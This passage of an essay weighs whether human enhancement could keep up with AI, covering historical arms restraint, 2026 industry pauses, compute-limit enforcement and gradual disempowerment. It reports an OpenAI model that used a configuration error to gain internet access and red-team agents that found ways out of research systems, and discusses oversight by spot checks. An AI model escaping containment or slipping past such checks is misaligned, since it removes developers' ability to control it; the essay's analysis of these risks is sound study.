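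Enhancing people worked well when they could make up for what the machine lacked. Drivers handled situations that the software couldn't, and office workers did the thinking. But where the person was the weak point, the simplest solution was to send a machine, since astronauts need air and soldiers can be shot. With the most advanced AI, people's judgment is still useful, but their slowness is already becoming a problem. The longer that continues, the more the choice will favor machines, as it did in space.

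These cases support the ease reading, but they hardly test the rivalry reading, because none of the developers feared the machine. Nobody at NASA, for example, wanted to delay space probes until astronauts could be altered to survive without breathing. The atomic bomb is a better test of the rivalry reading because many of the people who built it feared it, but no enhanced human could have done the same job.

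### Has it mattered who was first?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks most technologies are not races. When the United States built stealth bombers, for example, its rivals had planes that were only slightly worse. He expects a country two years behind in AI to have slightly worse AI, and thinks it could usually steal the technology and catch up. He also says some people who want to win the race are inconsistent, because they call AI an ordinary technology when someone raises its dangers but treat second place as a disaster when someone suggests a delay.

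His main exception is nuclear weapons. He overstates their effect when he says that America's brief lead was enough to win the Second World War. Germany had surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945, and Japan was already losing. Historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to make Japan surrender.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb then lasted four years, but it didn't stop a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of Berlin that June. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which was closely based on an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to it. A more ruthless government might have got more out of the monopoly by threatening to use its bombs. But even the clearest example of a race gave the winner only a temporary advantage.

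The bomb also shows that a project can continue after the rivalry that started it has ended. American scientists began the work largely because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos that December for this reason, but almost no one else did, and the project continued at full speed. There were new reasons to continue, since Japan was still fighting and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

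In business, being first has often been worth very little. Xerox had a computer with windows and a mouse eleven years before the Macintosh. It didn't sell one until 1981, for over $16,000, and found only about 25,000 buyers. Apple and then Microsoft made far more money from the same ideas.

Individual examples can support either side, so a broader count is more useful. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The companies that led these markets early in their growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Generative AI looks less extreme so far. OpenAI had a popular chatbot about four months before Google released one, and both companies now have enormous numbers of users. Google still hurried to respond to ChatGPT, despite the long record of failed pioneers.

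### What four cases can't settle

Four cases are very few, and their outcomes are already known. A different selection could easily change the tally. For example, since the 1940s, fighter pilots have worn suits that help them withstand sharp turns, while Shield AI plans to start producing an autonomous fighter jet in 2029. Adding that case would give the human route a lead of about eighty years. Requiring that people seriously proposed both routes also excludes any job for which one route looked too hopeless to propose.

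None of these technologies, including the atomic bomb and the driverless car, could do much to improve itself. But AI already writes most of the code at one leading developer, which could make a lead more valuable than it was in the past. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another when its AI becomes good enough to double the speed of its research. Over the next six months, it makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The second company is still six months behind, but it now has twice as much progress to make up. If the first company's AI keeps speeding up its research, the gap in progress will keep growing even if the second company stays six months behind.

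## Have rivals held back before, and could they do so for long enough here?

Rivals have held back for decades at a time, but usually from technologies that offered them little benefit or took a long time to become useful. AI offers much more, and so far its developers have held back only for weeks. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 lasted eleven days, and Anthropic has put off its next big training run by at least six weeks. Governments could probably enforce longer limits for a while, because the largest AI systems need huge numbers of chips that are hard to make and hide. But for human enhancement to have a real chance of keeping up, the limits might have to last more than twenty years, and they would get harder to enforce every year.

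### Technologies that people left alone

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she thinks were valuable but progressed far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

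Grace also doubts that restraint requires a world government or even a treaty. Countries with very different cultures have often settled on similar rules. She points to human cloning and gene editing, which hardly anyone pursues even though they might make a country more competitive.

In her simple game, as in some of the models of AI races above, each player does best by copying the other when building AI has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything. If both were certain that AI would destroy them, neither would build it whatever the other did, so convincing people of the danger could achieve much of what a treaty would.

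Her list shows that economic pressure is weaker than people often think. But delaying a strep vaccine did not make a country fall behind an enemy, and most of her other examples weren't races either. She includes nuclear and biological weapons but adds that they may not be useful. The most relevant cases here are those in which a country gave something up despite having rivals.

### Editing and cloning people

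In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to get into cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had safe ways to stop a father passing it on, so the girls had little to gain. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural variant that protects some people. A third edited child was born in 2019. At the end of that year, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan.

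A journalist at MIT Technology Review, not an inspector, exposed He Jiankui after finding his entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. By then he had already prepared his own publicity. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans and not reported them. A more discreet scientist might have kept the secret for years.

No worldwide treaty bans editing babies, but most countries with a policy on the practice forbid it. Baylis and colleagues (2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, a few with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed them. China made this a crime in 2021.

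Restraint on cloning has lasted even longer. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and Chinese researchers have since cloned monkeys, but nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005.

Rivals gave up very little by holding back on human cloning and embryo editing. A clone is roughly as clever as the original and takes just as long to grow up, and nobody can yet edit embryos for intelligence. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that no military has built an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, and that each decided this for itself. He adds that the record is much worse when others try to stop a major power from developing a technology it strongly wants.

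This restraint also slows the human enhancement that some people are counting on to keep up with AI. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would produce gene-edited babies. British clinics may not choose embryos for their predicted intelligence. Governments have been cautious about enhancing people while encouraging companies to build AI quickly.

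The restraint may be weakening. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a company whose backers include Sam Altman, had raised about $30 million to work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969. The United States lost little by giving these weapons up, because germs are unpredictable on a battlefield and it already had nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap, so they would mainly have helped poorer countries threaten the United States.

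The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which officially made medical products and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

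Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had stopped but had no good way to prove it. A country that shut down its AI projects would have the same problem.

Negotiators spent years on an inspection plan, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and could expose biotechnology companies' secrets. AI companies also have valuable secrets, so their governments could easily make the same objection.

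The Soviet Union gained little from its cheating, since it never used the weapons in a war and still lost the Cold War. A secret AI project might benefit its owner much sooner, because the owner could use the AI for research or business without revealing where the results came from.

### Tests that shake the ground

Nuclear powers have stopped testing their weapons twice, with very different results. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb in history.

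In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which were the easiest to detect from far away. They could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell underground tests from earthquakes, so they went on testing underground for decades.

A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never come into force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and the end of 2025. American officials have accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, which both deny.

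Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than they were in 1963. About 300 stations around the world monitor for shock waves and airborne radioactive material. They detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although it was less than a tenth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The leading country, the United States, also gave up little by pausing. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992 and could then study its weapons with computer simulations. China gave up more, because it had tested only 45 times. But all of these countries kept their bombs and gave up only a way of improving them. In October 2025, President Trump said the United States would start testing again, though it had not done so by the end of that year.

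| What rivals gave up | How large the gain looked | How others could check | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing babies | Small, and decades away | Hardly at all | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Cloning people | Small, and decades away | Hardly at all | About 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Small to the US, larger to the Soviet military | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
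| Nuclear tests, from 1958 | Large | Partly, from a distance | Under three years |
| Nuclear tests, from the 1990s | Small for countries with many tests behind them | A worldwide monitoring network | About 30 years for the US, Russia and China |

In only one pause in the table did every side have a large gain at stake. That pause is the most similar to the AI case, and it was also the shortest.

### What AI developers have agreed to so far

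The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Roussel and colleagues report that 64 percent of Americans polled thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a ban in the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. The statement shows that many people want restraint, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

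In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The letter is better evidence of rivalry than an executive's speech because the signatories were asking for limits on their own employers.

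On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that competitors who agree to slow down break antitrust law because their customers get less for their money.

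The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, but the July letter said competition discourages that. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them. Without the government's help, even rivals who all want to slow down may be unable to agree on how to do so.

The government's main response so far has been the White House Accord of September 29. The companies that signed it promised to police themselves, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI.

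The actual pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found ways to move between systems and reach the internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses before it resumed. The pause ended when OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs and did not depend on what its rivals did.

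Anthropic has delayed its next large training run from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready. It says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. METR had reported earlier in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

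These delays count against the strongest version of the rivalry argument, since Anthropic gave up several weeks while its competitors kept working. But outsiders can't easily tell how much it gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The delay is probably real, because the company had already disclosed it to investors in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. While it slowed work on a future product, Anthropic kept selling its current models and released new versions of them on November 9.

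Some critics think Anthropic's whole strategy makes the race worse. Anthropic tries to build leading AI itself and to show that developers can do so responsibly, hoping that others will copy its precautions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this also draws others into the race for superintelligence, and he considers the precautions far too weak to make up for that.

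### What changed in November

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of several AI companies again asked for limits. Amodei proposed that Congress require independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. OpenAI's founders argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a worldwide pact to keep AI under human control.

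A legal waiting period would bind every American developer, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's proposals as a way for big companies to impose costs that smaller ones can't afford. By early December, Congress had passed no new law.

A law in the United States would not bind China. In September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, and the quoted passages set no limit on the speed of AI development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to also share methods for testing advanced models. But Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times'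 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That could matter for human-AI teams, which are under the most pressure in war, but a promise to involve a person is hard to check and doesn't slow development. The two governments are also still trying to get ahead while they discuss shared dangers. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, which China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

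| Measure | Does it limit speed? | For how long? | Does it bind rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No, it asks for a ban | – | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | No, it asks governments to act | – | No |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | No, though rivals agreed in principle | – | No |
| OpenAI's training pause, September 2026 | Yes | 11 days | No |
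| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | – | Only by a voluntary promise |
| US–China dialogue, from September 2026 | No | – | Only to talk and report incidents |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Yes | At least six weeks | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Partly | 14 days per frontier model | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Partly, if Congress passes it | 60 to 90 days per model | American developers only |

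### Plans that would buy years

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers build it, so their choices can reduce the danger. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States couldn't go slowly for long enough without China's agreement. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

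Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and halt AI research worldwide while people work on human augmentation. In their 2025 book, they suggest that owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 should be illegal without international monitoring.

*If Anyone Builds It* points out that the augmentation work itself could be risky, because if scientists partly decoded how the brain stores thoughts, AI researchers might use the discovery before anyone had a working implant. A halt that allowed brain research would therefore also need rules about what AI developers could do with the results.

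Aguirre would stop less AI development. He describes the most dangerous AI as acting independently, handling many kinds of task and being highly capable, and he would allow systems that lack at least one of these properties. These include self-driving cars, which act independently but do only one job, and capable systems that only answer questions, which don't act independently. Developers who combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove they had been careless. He hopes this would lead companies to build tools for people instead.

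Aguirre's plan would help human-AI teams immediately, because companies could keep improving the tools. But it would be hard to keep the permitted systems from becoming agents. Aguirre concedes that making a system much better in one of the three respects tends to improve it in the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want more human enhancement, while Aguirre cites existing limits on human bioengineering as a precedent for limits on AI. His plan could keep ordinary people in charge of good tools, but it does nothing to speed up enhancement.

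### How to check a limit on computing

Training the most capable AI systems takes enormous computing power, which governments can measure much more easily than intelligence. Aguirre proposes limiting the total computing that goes into a model and its output to 10²⁷ calculations, more than any developer had used when he wrote in March 2025. He would also limit how fast a model runs to 10²⁰ calculations a second, roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do together.

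Enforcement would start with the chips. Only ASML makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced ones, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Each chip would sign messages with a built-in secret key that its owner can't read. Many phones already have similar security hardware.

A monitoring station can check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away, because light travels only about 600 kilometers in that time, there and back. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light.

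Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list. Developers train large models on thousands of chips linked by very fast connections, so this would stop anyone from secretly assembling a large group. A license could allow a chip to do a fixed amount of work before it needed permission to continue. The chips could also produce a signed record of the code, data and computing used to train a model, which inspectors could use to check that a developer had stayed within the limit without seeing the model itself.

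The system would have gaps, because most existing chips don't have all these features and China is developing its own chip industry. A government that controlled the locks could also use them to shut down a rival's computers. The Chinese government already has a similar worry, and in July 2025 its officials summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in the company's chips. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several authorities so that no one country could control the system. He admits that people would still object to the surveillance, and that such control would look a lot like nationalizing computing power.

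The bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at recognizing images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Suppose the same happened with advanced AI. To keep a given level of ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit by the same factor every year:

| Years after the limit begins | Limit needed | Time for a single H100 chip to reach it |
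|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | About 32,000 years |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | About 320 years |
| 10 | 10²³ | About 3 years |
| 15 | 10²¹ | About 12 days |
| 20 | 10¹⁹ | About 3 hours |

The last column assumes that the chip runs at its full speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The table is probably too pessimistic, because progress would slow if researchers couldn't run large experiments, and a method that works for images may not work as well for general AI. But it shows how inspectors' work could get harder over time. At first, they would be looking for a huge project that, like a nuclear test, is hard to hide. After twenty years, they could be looking for a single computer in an office, which would be even easier to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. A long halt would therefore have to restrict both chips and research into more efficient methods.

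### Weeks against decades

The waiting periods could add up over several generations of AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers six more generations of Anthropic's models after AI starts to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. Amodei's proposed law would add 360 to 540 days.

Even these totals are probably too high. During each wait, a company could keep working with its older models and human researchers, so a 14-day wait would delay the next model by less than 14 days.

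| Measure | Most time it is likely to buy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Six weeks, or longer if Anthropic extends it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, over six models | 12 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait by law, over six models | 12 to 18 months |
| Gan's common rule, which stretches 18 months to 69 | 4 years and 3 months |
| A worldwide halt | As long as countries keep to it |

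A child from an embryo chosen today could be a trained researcher in the mid-2050s. If general AI would otherwise arrive in October 2032, the median date on Metaculus, developers would have to hold back for more than 20 years. Six 90-day waits would postpone general AI to about April 2034, when the child would be six. A delay as long as the one in Gan's model would postpone it to the start of 2037, when the child would be nine.

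If AI would take until 2050 anyway, delaying it by about five years would give children born through embryo selection time to finish their training, but selection adds too little intelligence for them to keep up. If safe editing for a large gain in intelligence became possible in 2040, a date chosen only for illustration, the first edited children would finish their training in about 2069. Developers would have to delay AI by 19 years under the 2050 forecast and by 37 years under the 2032 one.

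Implants need less time in principle, because adults can use them. A four-year delay would be long enough for a large medical trial, but no implant that raises intelligence exists yet to test.

Under the present rules, a delay would not help much with gene editing either, because most countries with a policy on it forbid clinics to use it. A government that paused AI to give enhanced people time to grow up would also have to legalize creating them.

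## If enhanced humans came first, would autonomous AI still be built?

Autonomous AI would probably still be built. Enhanced people would still need sleep, salaries and years of training, while a company can run as many copies of an AI as its chips allow. Most of today's reasons for wanting autonomous AI would therefore remain. Enhancement might make that AI safer, which is the main hope of enhancement's leading supporters.

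Suppose that thousands of people become far more capable than anyone alive today, or that the first brain emulations are running, before anyone has built AI that exceeds human experts.

### Clues from the brain

Even if brain emulation were ahead and nearly finished, AI might still come first, because research on the brain can help AI developers long before anyone can copy a person. Bostrom calls the likely result neuromorphic AI, a machine that borrows some of the brain's principles without reproducing any particular brain. In his article for The Conversation, he considers this a bad route to AI because programmers could succeed at it without fully understanding what they had built.

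AI developers have borrowed from the brain before. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one exact position, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated two types of unit similar to these cells, without needing a map of the cat's whole brain. Its descendants, convolutional networks, dominated image recognition in the 2010s.

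Recent language models owe little to new brain research, but this worry would still apply if emulation were about to come first. In that case, the usual ways of improving AI must have stalled or governments must have stopped them. Developers who had run out of ideas would be especially eager for clues from the brain.

The risk also depends on the type of enhancement. Embryo selection reveals nothing about how neural circuits work, so it gives AI developers very little to copy.

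### Two dangerous steps instead of one

If emulations arrived first, someone could still build AI without the brain's limitations afterwards. Bostrom calls this a second transition, and humanity would have to survive both. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, he thinks emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition but is unsure about its effect on the total risk.

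He doubts each of the usual reasons for thinking emulations would be safe. We know how people behave, but not how an altered copy of a person would. A copy might inherit human values, but one good enough to do paid work might still be too crude to preserve the original person's kindness. The transition to emulations might also be slower than the transition to AI, which would give people more time to respond but also give more rivals time to catch up.

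The second transition should at least be less abrupt than going straight to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and the emulations might find it easier to control. The group that built the first emulations might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without hurrying.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that ordinary people who build AI directly face a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. If emulation comes first, it has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI that emulations build later has a 20 percent chance. The chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, so the total risk is 28 percent, only slightly lower than the risk of building AI directly.

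Now suppose the research might produce neuromorphic AI before it produces an emulation, and that this AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The last column shows how likely this can be before trying for emulation becomes as risky as building AI directly:

| Risk of the second transition | Risk of both transitions | Highest acceptable chance of neuromorphic AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 9% |
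| 15% | 23.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% | 35% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 44% |

The case for emulation therefore depends heavily on how much safer emulations would make the second transition.

According to Bostrom, the case for promoting emulation is stronger if you are pessimistic about ordinary people learning to control AI, and not too worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world with several competing powers. It is also stronger if you expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. Similar arrival times look unlikely at present, since the forecasts above put general AI well before emulation.

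### What would cleverer people work on?

Biological enhancement avoids the problems of emulation, but Bostrom expects it to make machines overtake us sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thinks it would be better on balance if more competent people managed the change, even if it came somewhat earlier.

The blogger tsvibt, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, has argued both sides. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he thinks that making people less intelligent clearly would not make AI less dangerous. He also thinks today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so he concludes that raising it would probably help, though he says this is not a proof.

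He also argues that good outcomes need more new ideas than bad ones. A surgeon has to know far more to heal a patient than to injure one. Developers can keep trying to build a powerful AI until they succeed, but they may get only one chance to make it safe. In that case they would need the brainpower to work out how to do it in advance.

His sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why the extra brainpower might advance AI more than AI safety, though he doesn't believe all of them. AI researchers can test many ideas in parallel and quickly see which work. Safety researchers may not be able to study the most important problems until a dangerous system exists. They also have to learn why earlier ideas failed before they can make progress, so adding people helps them less.

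This contrast is partly outdated, because safety researchers can learn something from existing systems, as OpenAI did when it had its own agents try to break out. But fixing a known weakness is easier than proving that a more intelligent system has no weaknesses.

Speeding up AI research and safety research equally would not be enough to put safety first. Suppose AI is 20 years away and the knowledge to make it safe is 30 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of both, AI arrives in 10 years and the safety knowledge in 15. In this example, safety comes first only if enhancement speeds up safety research more than 1.5 times as much as AI research.

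According to the sequel, safety research gains most from extremely intelligent people, while AI research also benefits from people who are only somewhat smarter than average. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived. The few IQ points that embryo selection might add today would therefore produce people who help AI research, but hardly any of the people safety research needs most.

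### Would smarter rivals cooperate?

Enhanced humans might see less need to risk building autonomous AI. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that if human scientists were already making very rapid progress in medicine and technology, there would be much less justification for rushing to build superhuman AI. This argument might persuade the public, but companies would still have a reason to build AI. A company can't sell access to other people's discoveries, and it would still earn more from software that replaced its expensive enhanced employees.

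tsvibt also hopes that smarter AI researchers would recognise the danger themselves, and that the others would find it hard to carry on if nearly all the cleverest people told them to stop. A commenter on his sequel doubts this. The commenter estimates that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about the danger from AI. If good judgment about the world's biggest problems has little to do with IQ, raising IQ could create more such problems without making anyone better at solving them.

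The AI company employees who signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter understood the danger but still wanted government help to slow down, which supports the doubt. More intelligence might help them design a better agreement, but they would still need their rivals to keep it.

Making AI safer could encourage a race. In the earlier example with two rivals, each Fast project had a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose both countries now have enhanced researchers, who reduce that to 5 percent, and each can build AI now or wait for a version with no risk. If the rival waits, building now is worth 0.95 − 0.05C, while waiting is worth 0.5 if the delay itself does no harm. Building now is therefore the better choice until C reaches 9, compared with 2.33 before. If C is 5, two rivals who would have waited now both race, which raises the combined risk from zero to 9.75 percent even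 though each project is safer.

Better researchers could also shorten the wait for the risk-free version, which would make waiting more attractive. Whether they help overall depends on which of these effects is larger.

Rivals might speed up AI development before any enhanced child had grown up. The sequel suggests that AI researchers could do so for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them, and that a government might do so if another country kept enhancement to itself.

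Enhanced researchers could also make a limit on computing chips harder to enforce. The sequel suggests that exceptional intelligence helps most with theory, which needs only ordinary computers.

Enhancement can still help without making people equal to machines. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the attempt to keep up "doomed", but they want smarter people to help solve the safety problem during a halt to AI development. In *New cause area*, tsvibt similarly calls a pause the top priority and enhancement a way out of it. He guesses that finding a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about a percentage point, and he thinks enhancement probably helps. On this view, enhancement would do much good only if people held AI back first.

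### Giving Grok an order by thought

People might also hope to avoid building autonomous AI by connecting themselves to AI, so that the machine always acts for a person. Neuralink tried a prototype that shows how this could work in autumn 2026, when its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak unaided. He can think "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and xAI's agent Grok takes control of the computer's operating system to carry it out, according to the Russian report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*.

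The engineers also enabled the implant to detect when he is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button. He used the system to phone his wife in a synthetic voice. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the new functions are prototypes that only one participant has tried, and that Neuralink has published no detailed figures for their speed, accuracy or reliability.

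Handing tasks to Grok gives him much more control, because he can now get things done that he would otherwise have to leave to a carer. But the implant transmits only his order. Grok decides which windows to open and what to click, just as it would if a healthy person had given the order aloud. If Grok improves enough to handle a week's work from one sentence, he will still choose the goal but will have less influence over how Grok reaches it.

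He also has to make sure the agent understood him. If each word independently had a 5.8 percent chance of being wrong, the rate Neuralink reported, an eight-word order would have a 38 percent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.942⁸). The agent could guess what he meant or ask him to confirm. Asking is safer but slower, so a competitor whose agent guessed well might win customers from one whose agent kept asking.

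### Why institutions need people

People can lose control of society this way even if every AI does what its owner asks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Workers can strike, taxpayers can demand a vote and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Workers have also received about 60 percent of the American economy's income for over a century, so businesses want to please them as customers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of that influence.

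A government that lives on oil money has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't depend on taxing their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. They also warn that these companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

Enhancement could delay this by keeping people useful for longer. But if only a minority had access to it, only they would keep their bargaining power. Competition could also change the enhanced people themselves. Kulveit and colleagues describe the economist Robin Hanson's picture of a world of emulations, in which most of the population are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Most of the minds would be human in origin, but few people would choose such a life.

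Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. People who see what is coming may protest, organise and change the law, and he expects serious social conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives. That is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but the protesters would need to act while governments still depended on their work and taxes.

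### Is delegation with oversight still control?

People can delegate work and still control it. A restaurant owner doesn't need to cook every meal to control the restaurant, because she can choose the menu, taste the food and dismiss the chef. Someone who gives an AI agent a goal, checks its work and can switch it off might have the same kind of control.

How well spot checks work depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether it can be undone. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its supervisor checks a random 50. At 30 seconds each, this takes her 25 minutes. She has about a 40 percent chance of finding a harmful action on any one day and a 92 percent chance over five days. That may be good enough if the harm is small and she can undo it. If a single action can cause irreversible harm, she has to check all 1,000 before the agent carries them out, which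 takes 8 hours and 20 minutes.

An enhanced supervisor who worked ten times as fast could check them all in 50 minutes. But if the agent then became ten times as fast too, she would again need 8 hours and 20 minutes. Her enhancement would have helped for a while, and how long would depend on how quickly the agent improved.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries that reject the rule may grow richer than those that adopt it.

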